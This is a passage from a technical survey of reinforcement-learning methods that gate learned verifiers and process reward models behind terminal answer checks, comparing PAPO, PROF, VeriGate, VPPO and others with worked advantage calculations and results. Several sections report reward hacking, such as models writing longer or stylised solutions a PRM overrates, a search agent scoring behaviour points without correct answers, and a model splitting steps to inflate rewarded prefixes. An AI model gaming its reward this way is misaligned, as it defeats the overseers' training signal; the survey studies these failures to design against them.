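The safeguards mattered. At step 40, the score was 13.10% when the researchers used the critic on every problem as soon as its overall error was low enough, compared with 15.33% when they kept the test for each problem. A run with 2,000-token chunks did as well as one with 10,000-token chunks for 50 steps, but its score later fell to 13.57%. The 2,000-token run also changed the spacing of the starting points. Dropping the full-length audits did less harm, and the score peaked at 18.66%.

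The critic was inaccurate even on qualifying problems. At step 40, in groups where it scored all 16 continuations, it overestimated the average result by 0.18. Subtracting the group's average removes only the part of that error that all 16 share. At step 80, the critic's advantages correlated at only 0.39 with those from terminal rewards. Even a perfect critic's correlation would be below 1, because a single ending is a noisy measure of how promising an unfinished solution was.

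This critic learns to predict how often the current model will pass the terminal check from a given point, whereas a PRM usually learns from labels whether a step is correct. The critic should give a high value to a mistake that the model usually corrects, and a low value to a true statement after which it rarely reaches a correct answer. Its errors are also easier to measure than a PRM's, because the trainer can let the model finish and compare the results with the estimate, while checking a PRM requires new labels.

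A critic trained on terminal results can still be exploited. Choudhury's PRM for household tasks was trained to predict success from real outcomes, but the agent learned to exploit it once the PRM was no longer updated. AC2 keeps retraining its critic, but on qualifying problems the training target is mostly the average of the critic's own estimates, so the audited quarter provides most of the fresh evidence there. If the terminal check accepts wrong answers, the critic will learn to assign high value to the text that leads to them.

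That last point applies to the experiment itself, because a language model graded the proofs. It scored them from 0 to 7, without a reference solution or marking scheme during training. GRPO learned from the same grader, so the comparison is fair, but the experiment did not compare a critic with an exact check.

AC2 also has to use each problem several times, because it needs earlier complete rollouts to measure the critic's accuracy on that problem. Wen and colleagues call this its largest limitation. If there were enough data to use every problem only once, the test would have no earlier rollouts to draw on.

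## Using a verifier only to rank correct answers

A terminal check scores all correct answers equally, but a learned verifier can rank them. If the verifier's scores count only for correct answers, the model cannot gain reward from wrong answers that the verifier mistakenly rates highly. Such false positives caused most of the collapses described earlier.

### Multiplying the check by the score

The simplest such gate multiplies the terminal check's result, $c$, by the verifier's score, $v$, so a wrong answer always gets zero.

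*HaPRL* uses this product to train agents that answer questions about high-resolution images by repeatedly cropping and enlarging parts of them. Its developers recorded how people searched the images for 1,104 training questions and condensed each recording into a short text trace. When the agent answers correctly, a frozen vision-language model compares the agent's search with the human one and scores the agent's search on five criteria, such as whether the crops show enough evidence for the answer.

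Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 44.3% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 34.0% when trained on answers alone. Three other models gained between 2.5 and 6.3 points. Most of Qwen3-VL-4B's gain depended on the human traces, which the answer-only run did not have. When the judge scored searches without a trace, the model reached 36.4%, 2.4 points above the answer-only run.

The plain product has a weakness when successes are rare. If one rollout in eight is right and the verifier scores it 0, all eight rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from its only success. *StructReward* avoids this by giving every right answer a minimum reward:

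$$r = 0.10\,f + c\,\big[0.25 + 0.75\,m\,(1+0.15\,k)\big]$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the response has the required format, $m$ is the share of its steps whose results match a reference solution, and $k$ is 1 if the last step agrees with the final answer. A correct answer in the required format scores at least 0.35, and a wrong one scores at most 0.10.

The step score $m$ comes from fixed matching rules instead of a learned verifier, but valid solutions with different intermediate results still lose credit. *StructReward* reports average gains of 3.6 to 4.4 points over its starting models. It does not compare these gains with those from training on answers alone, and its procedure includes other kinds of training, so the contribution of the gate is unknown.

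### Ranking in a separate advantage

Tan and colleagues tried the product on mathematics problems, with the same judge whose scores had caused a collapse when they were the whole reward. The gate prevented the collapse but brought almost no gain over the answer check. They then developed PAPO, which computes two advantages and adds them:

$$A_i = \frac{c_i-\bar c}{\sigma_c} + c_i\,\frac{v_i-\bar v_C}{\sigma_C}$$

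The first term is the usual GRPO advantage, computed from the answer check over the whole group. The second compares a correct answer's score with the mean $\bar v_C$ and standard deviation $\sigma_C$ of the correct answers' scores alone. It is zero for wrong answers, and for all answers if fewer than two are correct or all the correct ones have the same score.

Suppose four of eight answers are right, and the judge scores two of them 1 and the other two 0.5. The product gives advantages of +1.51 and +0.30 to the right answers and −0.90 to the wrong ones. PAPO gives +2, 0 and −1. It puts a wider gap between the better and weaker correct solutions, and the judge has no effect on the penalty for a wrong answer.

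The table shows each method's accuracy on OlympiadBench after training Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training signal | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer check only | 46.3 |
| Product of check and score | 46.7 |
| Two advantages, scores normalised over all rollouts | 49.6 |
| PAPO | 51.3 |

The third row includes wrong answers in the score comparison, each with a score of 0. Much of the second advantage then repeats the difference between right and wrong answers, so less of it helps rank the right ones.

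Tan and colleagues give two reasons for the product's weak result. The first is that the gap between right and wrong answers dominates the single normalisation in mixed groups, which the example partly shows. The second is that the product still gives almost no signal when every answer is right and the scores are similar. The second reason cannot explain why PAPO does better, because the two rules give the same advantages in an all-correct group, where $c$ is 1 for every answer and both rules normalise the scores. Any direct benefit of PAPO must therefore come from mixed groups.

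Across five models and six benchmarks, PAPO beat its outcome-only counterpart in 28 of 30 comparisons, with gains of 3.3 to 6.1 points on OlympiadBench. A larger judge that graded on five levels instead of three raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 51.3% to 54.7%. Both judges were given a reference solution, so they had more information than the answer check.

### Centring the scores of wrong answers

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a looser rule called PROGRS. It also adds a process term to the outcome advantage, but it scores wrong answers too. For a right answer, the term is the raw PRM score, and for a wrong answer, it is the PRM score minus the average score of the wrong answers in the group. PROGRS then multiplies the term by a weight.

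This centring stops the PRM from rewarding wrong answers on average, but an individual wrong answer can still receive a bonus. In one of the paper's examples, the model had to find the largest value of a fraction in four variables. It assumed that all four were equal and answered 3/4, but the true maximum is about 0.81. The argument was neat, and the PRM scored it 0.736. The wrong answers in the group averaged 0.643, so this one received a bonus of 0.093 before weighting.

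In a group of eight with both correct and wrong answers, the outcome advantage of a wrong answer is −0.38 or lower, so a bonus of 0.093 would only reduce the penalty unless its weight were above 4. If all eight answers are wrong, the outcome advantage is zero, so the PRM alone determines the direction of the update, which makes the 3/4 solution more likely. PROGRS is therefore not a gate in the sense used in this section.

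Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that centring leaves the average update unchanged and only reduces its variance, as a baseline would. The argument fails because the rule subtracts the average from wrong answers only, and whether an answer is wrong depends on what the model wrote. By the identity used earlier for verifier scores,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] = \nabla_\theta P(\text{wrong}) = -\nabla_\theta P(\text{right})$$

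which is not zero in general. If the average score of the wrong answers is treated as a fixed number, subtracting it adds a push towards right answers. That is probably why centring matters so much in practice. On MATH-500, PROGRS reached 74.9% with centring and 67.8% without it.

The outcome-only comparison, DAPO, reached 69.7% on the same benchmark with twice as many rollouts per problem. Those figures are for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the rollout count doesn't include the compute needed to run a 7-billion-parameter PRM. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the results were mixed. PROGRS led on MATH-500 by 81.5% to 77.3%, but on AMC 2023, another competition set, it scored 57.0%, compared with 66.0% for a DAPO baseline.

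### Filtering instead of scoring

A verifier can also decide which rollouts to train on. Such filters can distort training, but *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses one with restrictions that limit the distortion.

The PROF method generates more rollouts than it needs, for example 16 to keep 8. It separates right answers from wrong ones and keeps as close to equal numbers of each as the group allows. Among the right answers, it keeps those with the highest average step scores. One version keeps a random selection of the wrong answers, and another keeps those with the lowest scores. GRPO then computes the advantages of the remaining rollouts from the answer check alone.

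The next table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks. "Added score" means adding the PRM's average step score to the outcome reward.

| Starting model | Answer check only | Added score | PROF, right answers filtered | PROF, both filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

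For every model, filtering beat adding the verifier's score, and filtering only the right answers also beat the answer check alone. Filtering the wrong answers as well is riskier. If the verifier mistakenly gives a wrong answer a high score, that answer drops out of the update and receives neither a reward nor a penalty. This may be why filtering both right and wrong answers did worse than the answer check on LLaMA, since the PRM came from the Qwen family and probably judged LLaMA's unfamiliar solutions less accurately.

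To measure what the filter removes, Ye and colleagues also had Claude, another language model, look for flawed reasoning in 2,000 solutions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced before training. Claude found flaws in 26.3% of the solutions with correct answers. Discarding the half of these solutions with the lowest PRM scores removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, compared with about 50% expected from discarding half at random.

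Out of 1,000 correct answers, the filter would therefore discard about 173 flawed solutions and 327 sound ones. Flawed solutions would make up 26% of the correct answers before filtering and 18% after. This is an inefficient way to remove bad reasoning, but the update only fails to reinforce the discarded sound solutions and does not make them less likely.

### Right answers that the verifier rejects

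The other gates can penalize a sound solution. Suppose seven of eight answers are right. The verifier gives six of them a score of 1, but it wrongly reports a fatal flaw in the seventh and gives it 0. The table shows the advantages under each rule, where PROF keeps four of the eight rollouts.

| Rule | Six right answers, scored 1 | Right answer, scored 0 | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
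| Product | +0.58 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| PAPO | +0.79 | −2.07 | −2.65 |
| PROGRS | +0.38 plus a bonus | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| PROF | +0.58 for the three kept | 0 | −1.73 |

Under the product, the correct answer that the verifier rejected gets the same advantage as the wrong answer. The false rejection also shrinks the wrong answer's penalty from −2.65 to −1.73. PAPO keeps that penalty at −2.65 and ranks the rejected answer above the wrong one, but it penalizes the rejected answer more than the product does. Under either rule, passing the terminal check does not determine the sign of an answer's advantage.

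PROGRS never gives a correct answer a negative advantage, because it adds a score that cannot fall below zero. But a correct answer with a small advantage can still lose probability to answers with larger advantages, because probabilities sum to one.

PAPO is also insensitive to the severity of a criticism. If the judge gives the seventh answer 0.5, the score for a generally correct solution with small gaps, the advantage is still −2.07, because normalisation removes the scale of the scores. The product gives a milder −0.90.

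Larger groups make this worse. If eight answers in a group of 16 are right and one of those eight scores lower than the other seven, PAPO gives it an advantage of −1.65 and each wrong answer an advantage of −1. The update therefore discourages that right answer more than the wrong ones. This cannot happen in groups of eight, Tan and colleagues' default size.

When all eight answers are right, the verifier alone determines the direction of the update under both rules. If it rejects one answer, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as the answer check would give a single wrong answer in a group of eight. Groups with all correct answers become more common as the model improves, so the verifier's influence grows during training. The share of groups in which PAPO's process term was active rose from about 30% to 70%.

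#### Does a minimum reward help?

A minimum reward, like the one in *StructReward*, helps only if it is large compared with the bonus. Suppose every right answer gets 1 and the verifier can add up to $\beta$. In the group with seven right answers, if the verifier rejects one and gives the other six the full bonus, the rejected answer keeps a positive advantage only if $\beta$ is below 1/6. StructReward's process term is much larger than its minimum, so a right answer with no matching steps would have an advantage of about −1.42 in this group if the other six matched fully.

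*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller bonus. For each correct answer, the method measures how similar its training effect on the model would be to that of an expert's solution, using only the model's last layer. Correct answers with above-average similarity receive a reward of 1 plus a bonus capped at a modest amount, and other correct answers receive 1. The paper proves that the bonus never lowers a correct answer's reward.

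The proof covers the reward but not the advantage. In a check on six problems, right answers that used the expert's method had an average similarity of 0.45, compared with 0.13 for right answers that used another method. In a group with equal numbers of both and no wrong answers, the expert's method receives a reward of 1.08 and the alternative receives 1.00. Normalisation turns these rewards into advantages of +1 and −1, so a bonus of 0.08 is enough to make a valid method less likely. If the group instead has six right answers by the expert's method, one by another method and one wrong answer, the alternative has an advantage of +0.32. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that normalisation lowers the relative advantage of right answers that use another method, and regard this as the purpose of the training method.

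The results show no harm from this so far. With Qwen3-4B, single-attempt accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.7 points on four competition benchmarks, from outcome-only scores between 2.4% and 8.0%. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts also rose on all four, which would be surprising if it had lost useful alternatives.

### When the ranking is worth having

Two experiments show that a bad ranking can lower final accuracy even when the gate works perfectly. Tan and colleagues replaced the judge's scores in PAPO with random numbers and left the rest of the method unchanged. Random scores add only noise to the update, but final accuracy on OlympiadBench fell from 49.7% with the real judge to 37.4% with three score levels and 38.5% with five. Both results were below the 43.0% reached with the answer check alone.

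*HaPRL* tested systematically wrong scores by pairing each question with the human trace from another question, so that the judge compared the agent's search with a good search of the wrong image. Although wrong answers still received no reward, average accuracy fell to 28.6%, below the 34.0% of outcome-only training and the 31.4% of the model before reinforcement learning. With 10% of the recorded mouse events disturbed instead, accuracy was 41.7%, so the method tolerates small errors in the traces.

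PAPO's judge was much better than random at this task. Tan and colleagues compared its scores with those of human annotators on a set of solutions, 332 of which had right answers. The judge gave 87 of these less than full marks, and a majority of the annotators thought the solution deserved more in only about five cases. It scored about 13 too high. Most of its criticisms were therefore justified on these problems, which explains how a rule that penalizes rejected answers so heavily can still improve the model. However, the comparison covered only solutions from before training.

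A verifier used this way needs to score correct answers accurately, so that a low score usually reflects a real weakness in the solution. The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones may add little, because the terminal check already does that. A judge that compares solutions with a single reference may rank correct answers poorly when several methods are valid, even if it rarely accepts a wrong answer.

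If the verifier's accuracy is doubtful, filtering correct answers is more cautious than ranking them. When Ye and colleagues switched to a weaker PRM with 1.5 billion parameters, PROF still averaged 51.0%, compared with 49.9% for the answer check. But PROF learns nothing from a group whose answers are all correct, so it loses some of the signal that ranking is meant to recover.

Reducing the weight of the ranking can also lower accuracy. Halving PAPO's process term lowered it by about 3 points. A better compromise may be to use the verifier early and then stop. *HaPRL* tested this by training one agent with the product and another on answers alone, using 400 questions, and then training both on answers alone with 600 more. The second stage raised the first agent from 36.6% to 42.8% and the other only from 32.6% to 33.5%. Stopping early limits the time the agent has to adapt to the verifier,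 and what it learned from the verifier seems to last. However, the evidence comes from one model and one kind of task.

The gain also depends on how often the model succeeds. When many groups are all correct, ranking can extract a training signal from rollouts that would otherwise provide none, but the model can already solve these problems, so the benefit has to carry over to harder ones. When a group has only one correct answer, PAPO is identical to GRPO. When a group has none, every gate in this section that excludes wrong answers from scoring provides no training signal.

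## Using a verifier when every attempt fails, or only to scale the update

Ranking correct answers has no effect on prompts that the model never solves. Some partial gates therefore use the learned verifier only on those prompts. Others use the verifier to adjust the size of an advantage, while the terminal check still determines its sign.

### A fallback for groups with no correct answer

VeriGate, Agrawal and colleagues' fallback method, is ordinary GRPO when a group contains both right and wrong answers. If all the answers are right, there is no update. If all are wrong, a PRM scores the steps, and those scores alone determine the advantages. With their smaller model, PRM scores therefore determine the update on nearly half of the MATH prompts at the start of training.

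Let $r_{i,j}$ be the PRM's score for step $j$ of rollout $i$, which has $S_i$ steps. VeriGate adds up the scores from each step onwards and normalises the sums:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma_c}$$

Here $\bar c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sums for all steps in the group. All tokens in a step share its advantage. A step that looks good gets a low sum if it leads to poor later steps, and a doubtful step gets a high sum if it leads to good ones.

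Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every sum in a group, or multiplying every sum by the same positive factor, leaves the advantages unchanged. A habit that inflated all the sums equally would therefore not raise any rollout's advantage. But a new habit usually appears in only some of the rollouts, and it still raises the advantages of those rollouts. Ordinary GRPO has the same invariance for whole-rollout rewards, and it did not prevent the collapses described earlier.

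The proof also applies to the sums, not to the step scores. Suppose a group has two wrong solutions, one with two steps and one with six. If the PRM scores every step 0, all the advantages are zero. If it scores every step 0.5, the sums are 1.0 and 0.5 in the short solution and run from 3.0 down to 0.5 in the long one. The first step of the short solution then gets an advantage of −0.58 and the first step of the long one gets +1.73, so the update favours the opening of the longer solution even though the PRM scored every step the same.

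Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Process Advantage Signal Shaping*, call this problem the "cumulative trap". Summing positive scores can make solutions longer, and summing negative scores can cut exploration short. Their method averages the scores instead, and normalises the process, outcome and format rewards separately. The summed scores in Cheng and colleagues' failed run had a similar weakness. VeriGate is less exposed to this problem because it uses the sums only when every answer is wrong.

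### What the gate adds

The next table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of two Qwen2.5-Instruct models on six mathematics benchmarks. In the "PRM as reward" runs, the reward for a rollout was the product of its step scores.

| Training signal | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 24.8 | 42.0 |
| PRM as reward | 10.0 | 40.9 |
| PRM as reward, only in all-wrong groups | 26.7 | not tested |
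| VeriGate's step advantages in every group | 21.7 | not tested |
| VeriGate | 27.8 | 43.6 |

The smaller model collapsed when the PRM set the reward. Even on grade-school problems, it scored 31.2%, compared with 71.1% after training on the answer check. Wrong solutions that the PRM rated highly tended to be longer than other wrong solutions and to overuse certain stylistic words.

The larger model lost only about one point. Unlike the smaller model, it was trained with LoRA, a technique that updates only a small set of added parameters. That difference, as well as size, may have limited how far the larger model could move towards text that the PRM overrates.

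At 1.5 billion parameters, the gate mattered more than the step-by-step credit. Adding the gate to the collapsed baseline brought accuracy to 26.7%, 1.1 points below the full method.

Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% and 12%, which are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark. In percentage points, VeriGate beat the answer check by 3.0 and 1.6. About 70% of the smaller model's gain came from one benchmark, AMC, and a third of the larger model's gain came from one extra AIME problem. With the smaller model, the best outcome-only method, Dr. GRPO, averaged 26.6%, which was 1.2 points below VeriGate.

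### Is a verifier useful where the model always fails?

A PRM's scores are least reliable on hard prompts, where outcome-only training most needs help. Agrawal and colleagues found that their PRM separated right from wrong solutions reasonably well on MATH-500, much less well on OlympiadBench, and worst on DAPO-MATH. It gave low scores to many correct solutions to the harder problems. Their models also failed all eight attempts most often on DAPO-MATH.

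This does not settle whether the fallback works. In an all-wrong group, the PRM only has to give higher scores to the failures that contain more useful reasoning, and it could do that tolerably well even if it often rejected correct solutions.

Agrawal and colleagues came closest to testing this case by training only on 2,969 MATH problems that the smaller model still failed on every attempt after one pass of GRPO. VeriGate then averaged 24.7% on the six benchmarks, compared with 14.9% for GRPO. The PRM evidently helped on other problems, but the comparison leaves out the untrained model, so part of the gap may come from GRPO making the model worse. Training with the ungated PRM reward reached 23.4% here, so it does not always collapse as it did on the full training set.

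There is less evidence that the fallback helps a model solve hard problems. In a comparison where both models almost always failed, the model trained with VeriGate answered correctly 1.6% of the time and the model trained on the ungated PRM reward 1.7%. The VeriGate model exploited the PRM less. Its solutions scored lower than the ungated model's under the PRM used in training (0.20 vs. 0.51) but higher under a different PRM (0.14 vs. 0.03).

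In *Mosaic*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) made nearly the opposite choice. They train web research agents whose work spans several sessions, for example when an agent summarises a full context and continues from the summary. For every session except the last, the method measures how much the session raised the model's own probability of giving the true answer. It normalises these changes among sessions of the same type and adds a tenth of the result to the session's advantage.

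If every rollout fails and a session has no other advantage, Mosaic keeps the correction only if it is negative. A session that seemed to bring the agent closer to the answer gets no reward, while one that seemed to lead it away gets a penalty. This prevents a local score from reinforcing a failed attempt, but the update can then only discourage what the agent did, which shifts probability to untested alternatives.

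Mosaic blocks positive corrections in all-wrong groups even though its local signal uses the answer key, whereas VeriGate's PRM judges only the reasoning. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, Mosaic reached 38.9% with context summaries, compared with 35.3% when every session received the same outcome advantage. With subagents, the scores were 32.5% and 31.4%. Xu and colleagues' ablations remove whole parts of the method rather than the gates, so they do not show whether blocking these corrections helped, and neither paper tests the other's rule.

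*VH-GPO* (2026) avoids this choice by trying to produce a real success when every rollout fails. A frozen teacher model takes over from a saved point in a failed attempt and tries to finish the task. If the environment confirms that the teacher succeeded, a frozen copy of the student tries to finish from various points along the teacher's path. The evidence comes from completed tasks, but the method needs an environment that can return to earlier states and a teacher that can solve the task.

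### When a hard gate leaves nothing to learn from

Gates that require a correct answer work worst at the start of training, when the model may not produce any. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes both this problem and the reward hacking that led to the gate.

Verma trained a search agent with a reward that added scores for correctness, use of evidence and efficient searching. By step 1,000, the training reward had reached about 0.50, but exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent could earn the scores for evidence and efficiency without answering correctly. The run later collapsed, and doubling the maximum response length did not prevent another collapse.

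The solution was to multiply the behaviour scores by a gate that depends on $F_1$, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 1:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(F_1)\,b$$

Here $b$ is the combined behaviour score. The gate is 0 with no overlap, 0.17 at an overlap of 0.3 and 0.73 for a full match, so a partly right answer can earn some credit for behaviour.

Verma warns that this works only if the agent sometimes earns a correctness score. In a long web task such as completing a form, a gate that opens only on final success gives every intermediate step zero reward until the agent first succeeds. But if the steps are rewarded without a gate, the agent can keep earning reward by filling in fields and never submit the form.

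Verma's proposed compromise always applies rewards and penalties for format, safety and repeated actions. It rewards progress only when a program confirms it, for instance by checking that the fields contain the right values, and rewards efficiency only after confirmed progress or success. The additional checks along the way replace part of the learned verifier's job. Verma gives this as practical advice, without a controlled comparison, and an agent can learn from the always-on rewards to act in the right format without learning to solve the task.

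*ExpRL* (2026) deals with the same problem by changing the reward during training. A judge first compares partial solutions with a reference and rewards progress towards it. Training then switches to right-or-wrong rewards for the final answer. In this later stage, the model gets no reward for bad habits it learned from the judge unless its final answer is correct, but outcome training still has to remove those habits.

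### Keeping the sign of the outcome advantage

If a group contains both right and wrong answers, it is safer to let the verifier adjust only the size of each step's update. *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (2026) does this with a method called TASPO, which multiplies the outcome advantage at each turn by a positive weight. The weights in a rollout average 1. In a failed rollout with two turns and an advantage of −1, the better turn might get −0.6 and the worse one −1.4. Because the weights are positive, the verifier's scores can shrink the better turn's penalty but can't turn it into a reward.

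Mosaic uses a similar multiplier based on the number of sessions. Among successful rollouts, those with fewer sessions get a larger advantage. Among failed rollouts, those with more sessions get a smaller penalty, on the theory that a short one may have stopped too early. The multiplier stays between 0.8 and 1.2, so it never changes the sign of the advantage.

A verifier can still bias the average update when every advantage keeps its sign. Suppose a harmless phrase appears equally often in right and wrong answers, with advantages of +1 and −1. Training on the terminal check alone would make the phrase neither more nor less likely on average. If the verifier scores the phrase highly, a scaling rule might give it a weight of 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures. Its average advantage is then (1.2 − 0.8)/2, or +0.2, and the phrase becomes more common. The TASPO paper therefore limits its guarantee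 to the advantages and notes that the direction of the parameter update can still change.

The protection is stronger for errors that always lead to a wrong answer. In groups with both correct and incorrect attempts, such a step can get only negative advantages, however highly the verifier rates it. When the attempts in a group are all correct or all incorrect, the advantage is zero, and scaling it leaves it at zero.

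Mosaic adds its session corrections to the base advantage instead of multiplying by them, so it needs a separate rule to preserve the advantage's sign. With a base advantage of +0.5, a correction of −0.3 gives +0.2. A correction of −0.8 would give −0.3 and reverse the sign, so Mosaic drops the correction and leaves the advantage at +0.5.

This creates an odd jump. A correction of −0.5 reduces the advantage to zero, but one of −0.51 leaves it at +0.5, so a session with a worse score can get a larger advantage. Stopping the reduction at zero would avoid this. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) does something similar when it trains the vision part of a model, setting an advantage to zero if its sign conflicts with a separate judgement of whether the model perceived the image correctly.

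The jump should seldom matter in mixed groups under Mosaic's published settings. With eight rollouts, the base advantage in a mixed group is always at least 0.30 in size, so a correction could exceed it only if the score were more than three standard deviations from the mean. In uniform groups, the base advantage comes only from the session count and is at most 0.1 when all rollouts fail or 0.2 when all succeed. An ordinary score can produce a correction larger than that, so the rule mainly affects uniform groups.

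Additive methods without such a rule can reverse the sign of the advantage set by the outcome. In the earlier GRPO-VPS example from Wang and colleagues, the advantage of a segment in a wrong rollout went from −0.25 to +0.11 because the segment made the right answer more probable. Mosaic's rule would have left it at −0.25. *PRPO* (2026) adds a rollout's outcome advantage to each of its step advantages, which makes a reversal less likely but doesn't rule it out.

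### Rewarding the good part of a failed rollout

Sometimes the designer wants to reverse the outcome's sign. In the coat problem, the solution that ends at $80 begins with a correct step, but a rule that preserves the sign must penalise that step.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use a PRM only to find the first error in a wrong solution. Their method, VPPO, treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the error and rewards the text before it. Before subtracting a baseline, each token gets

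$$A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer is right} \\ 0.5 & \text{if it is wrong and the token is in the rewarded prefix} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The method averages these values over the tokens in each rollout, then over the group, and subtracts this baseline from each value. Suppose two of eight answers are right, and the rewarded prefix makes up a third of each wrong one. The baseline is 0.375, so right answers get +0.625, rewarded prefixes get +0.125 and the rest of each wrong answer gets −0.375. The method still provides a signal when all eight answers are wrong, because the rewarded prefixes get +0.33 and the rest gets −0.17.

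This use suits a PRM better than treating its scores as rewards, because benchmarks such as ProcessBench test how well it finds the first error. But if the PRM misses an error, the prefix includes the faulty step, which may become more likely. If it places the first error too early, training penalises the correct steps after that point, much as GRPO would.

Of 3,000 failed rollouts, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and these steps made up 34% of the solution on average. Liu and colleagues also found eight AIME 2025 problems that the model failed in 32 fresh attempts but solved at least once when it continued from a good prefix. This result is weaker evidence than it seems because 32 continuations from each of up to 32 prefixes give the model as many as 1,024 more chances.

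The model soon learned to exploit the reward by splitting its work into many small steps, so that more correct text came before the first error. Liu and colleagues responded by leaving the last part of the prefix unrewarded, over as many tokens as the prompt contains. This greatly reduced the number of steps.

With the shortened prefix, three Qwen3 models scored on average 1.4 to 1.9 points higher across eight benchmarks than they did with GRPO. Mixing the PRM's average score into the reward gave worse results than GRPO for all three models.

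*OPOD* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) can reward a failed rollout if its reasoning makes the reference answer more likely. It trains one student model with separate teachers for text, images and audio. The teacher computes the log-probability of the reference answer with and without the student's reasoning, and OPOD rewards the student for the difference, called the "reasoning gain".

A second bonus, for the teacher's confidence in the student's answer, counts only if the answer is right. Confidence is a log-probability, so it is never above zero, and a right answer can lose reward through this term. Every wrong answer gets zero, the best possible value. The term therefore ranks right answers against each other but cannot raise them above wrong ones.

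Both terms have a weight of 0.2, and OPOD limits the size of each to 2 before weighting. If the task reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a right answer's total reward can be as low as 0.2 and a wrong one's as high as 0.4. The outcome usually has the larger effect, but the rule doesn't guarantee it. If every answer is wrong, normalisation cancels the small weight, and the teacher's reasoning gain can determine the direction of the update.

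Removing the reasoning gain lowered the average on 12 benchmarks from 70.8% to 69.2%, and removing the confidence term lowered it to 69.4%. Each figure comes from a single run. OPOD also pulls the student towards its teachers through a separate loss that is not gated on correctness, so these results do not show how the reasoning gain would work in a method that relied on it alone.

### The partial gates compared

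The table covers the partial gates from this section and earlier ones, along with closely related rules. "Score" means the output of each method's learned or model-based signal.

| Rule | When the score counts | Errors that can get through | Signal recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of check and score | The answer is right | A low score can penalise a sound answer | Differences among right answers |
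| PAPO | At least two answers are right and their scores differ | A low score can penalise a sound answer, even if the criticism is minor | Differences among right answers, including all-right groups |
| PROF | When choosing which rollouts to keep | The filter can discard sound answers, or wrong ones that deserved a penalty | A preference for better-scored right answers in mixed groups |
| PROGRS | Always, with wrong answers' scores centred | An overrated wrong answer can gain probability in an all-wrong group | Differences among both right and wrong answers |
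| AC2 | The critic has recently been accurate on the problem | Critic errors that differ between continuations | Advantages for unfinished rollouts |
| Verma's smooth gate | In proportion to partial correctness | Overrated behaviour in partly right answers | Differences in behaviour among partly right answers |
| VeriGate | Every answer is wrong | Overrated steps can gain probability, and sums can favour long solutions | Step-level signal in all-wrong groups |
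| Mosaic's session corrections | When they would not reverse the base advantage; only if negative when all fail and the base is zero | Unfair penalties, and credit for the wrong session | Differences between sessions |
| TASPO | As a positive weight on a nonzero outcome advantage | Credit for the wrong turn, and a gradual drift towards overrated text | Differences between turns in mixed groups |
| VPPO | The answer is wrong | Steps after a missed error can gain probability | Credit for good prefixes, including in all-wrong groups |
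| OPOD | Confidence if the answer is right; reasoning gain always | Reasoning that raises the teacher's probability without leading the student to the answer | Differences among right answers and among failures |

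## When the final check is itself wrong

Every gate described so far assumes the terminal check is correct, so it passes on the check's errors. If the check accepts a wrong answer, strict gating reinforces that answer, and a product gate such as HaPRL's also scales the reinforcement by the learned verifier's score. If the check rejects the only right answer in a group, all the attempts appear to have failed, and VeriGate then uses the PRM to determine the update even though the model solved the problem.

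In Gupta and Joshi's survey, rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers they fail to recognise, while unit tests and language-model judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones.

### How random errors shrink the learning signal

Let $c^*$ be 1 if an answer is really right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $c$ be the check's result. Suppose the check accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho_+$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho_-$, whatever the answer looks like. Then

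$$\mathbb{E}[c\mid c^*] = \rho_+ + (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,c^*$$

A wrong answer earns $\rho_+$ on average and a right one earns $1-\rho_-$. The first term is the same for every rollout, so the baseline removes it. What remains is the true result multiplied by

$$J = 1-\rho_+-\rho_-$$

Before any division by the standard deviation, the average update is therefore $J$ times the update from a perfect check. $J$ is also the share of right answers the check accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts.

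Gupta and Joshi list error rates for two checks on the MATH-500 benchmark. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, so its $J$ is about 0.90. A language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, which gives a $J$ of about 0.50.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds a second factor. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) shows that the multiplier becomes $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true results and $\tilde\sigma$ is that of the check's results. The table applies this formula to the two MATH-500 checks.

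| Model's true success rate on the prompt | Rule-based checker | Language-model verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 95% | 0.55 | 0.28 |

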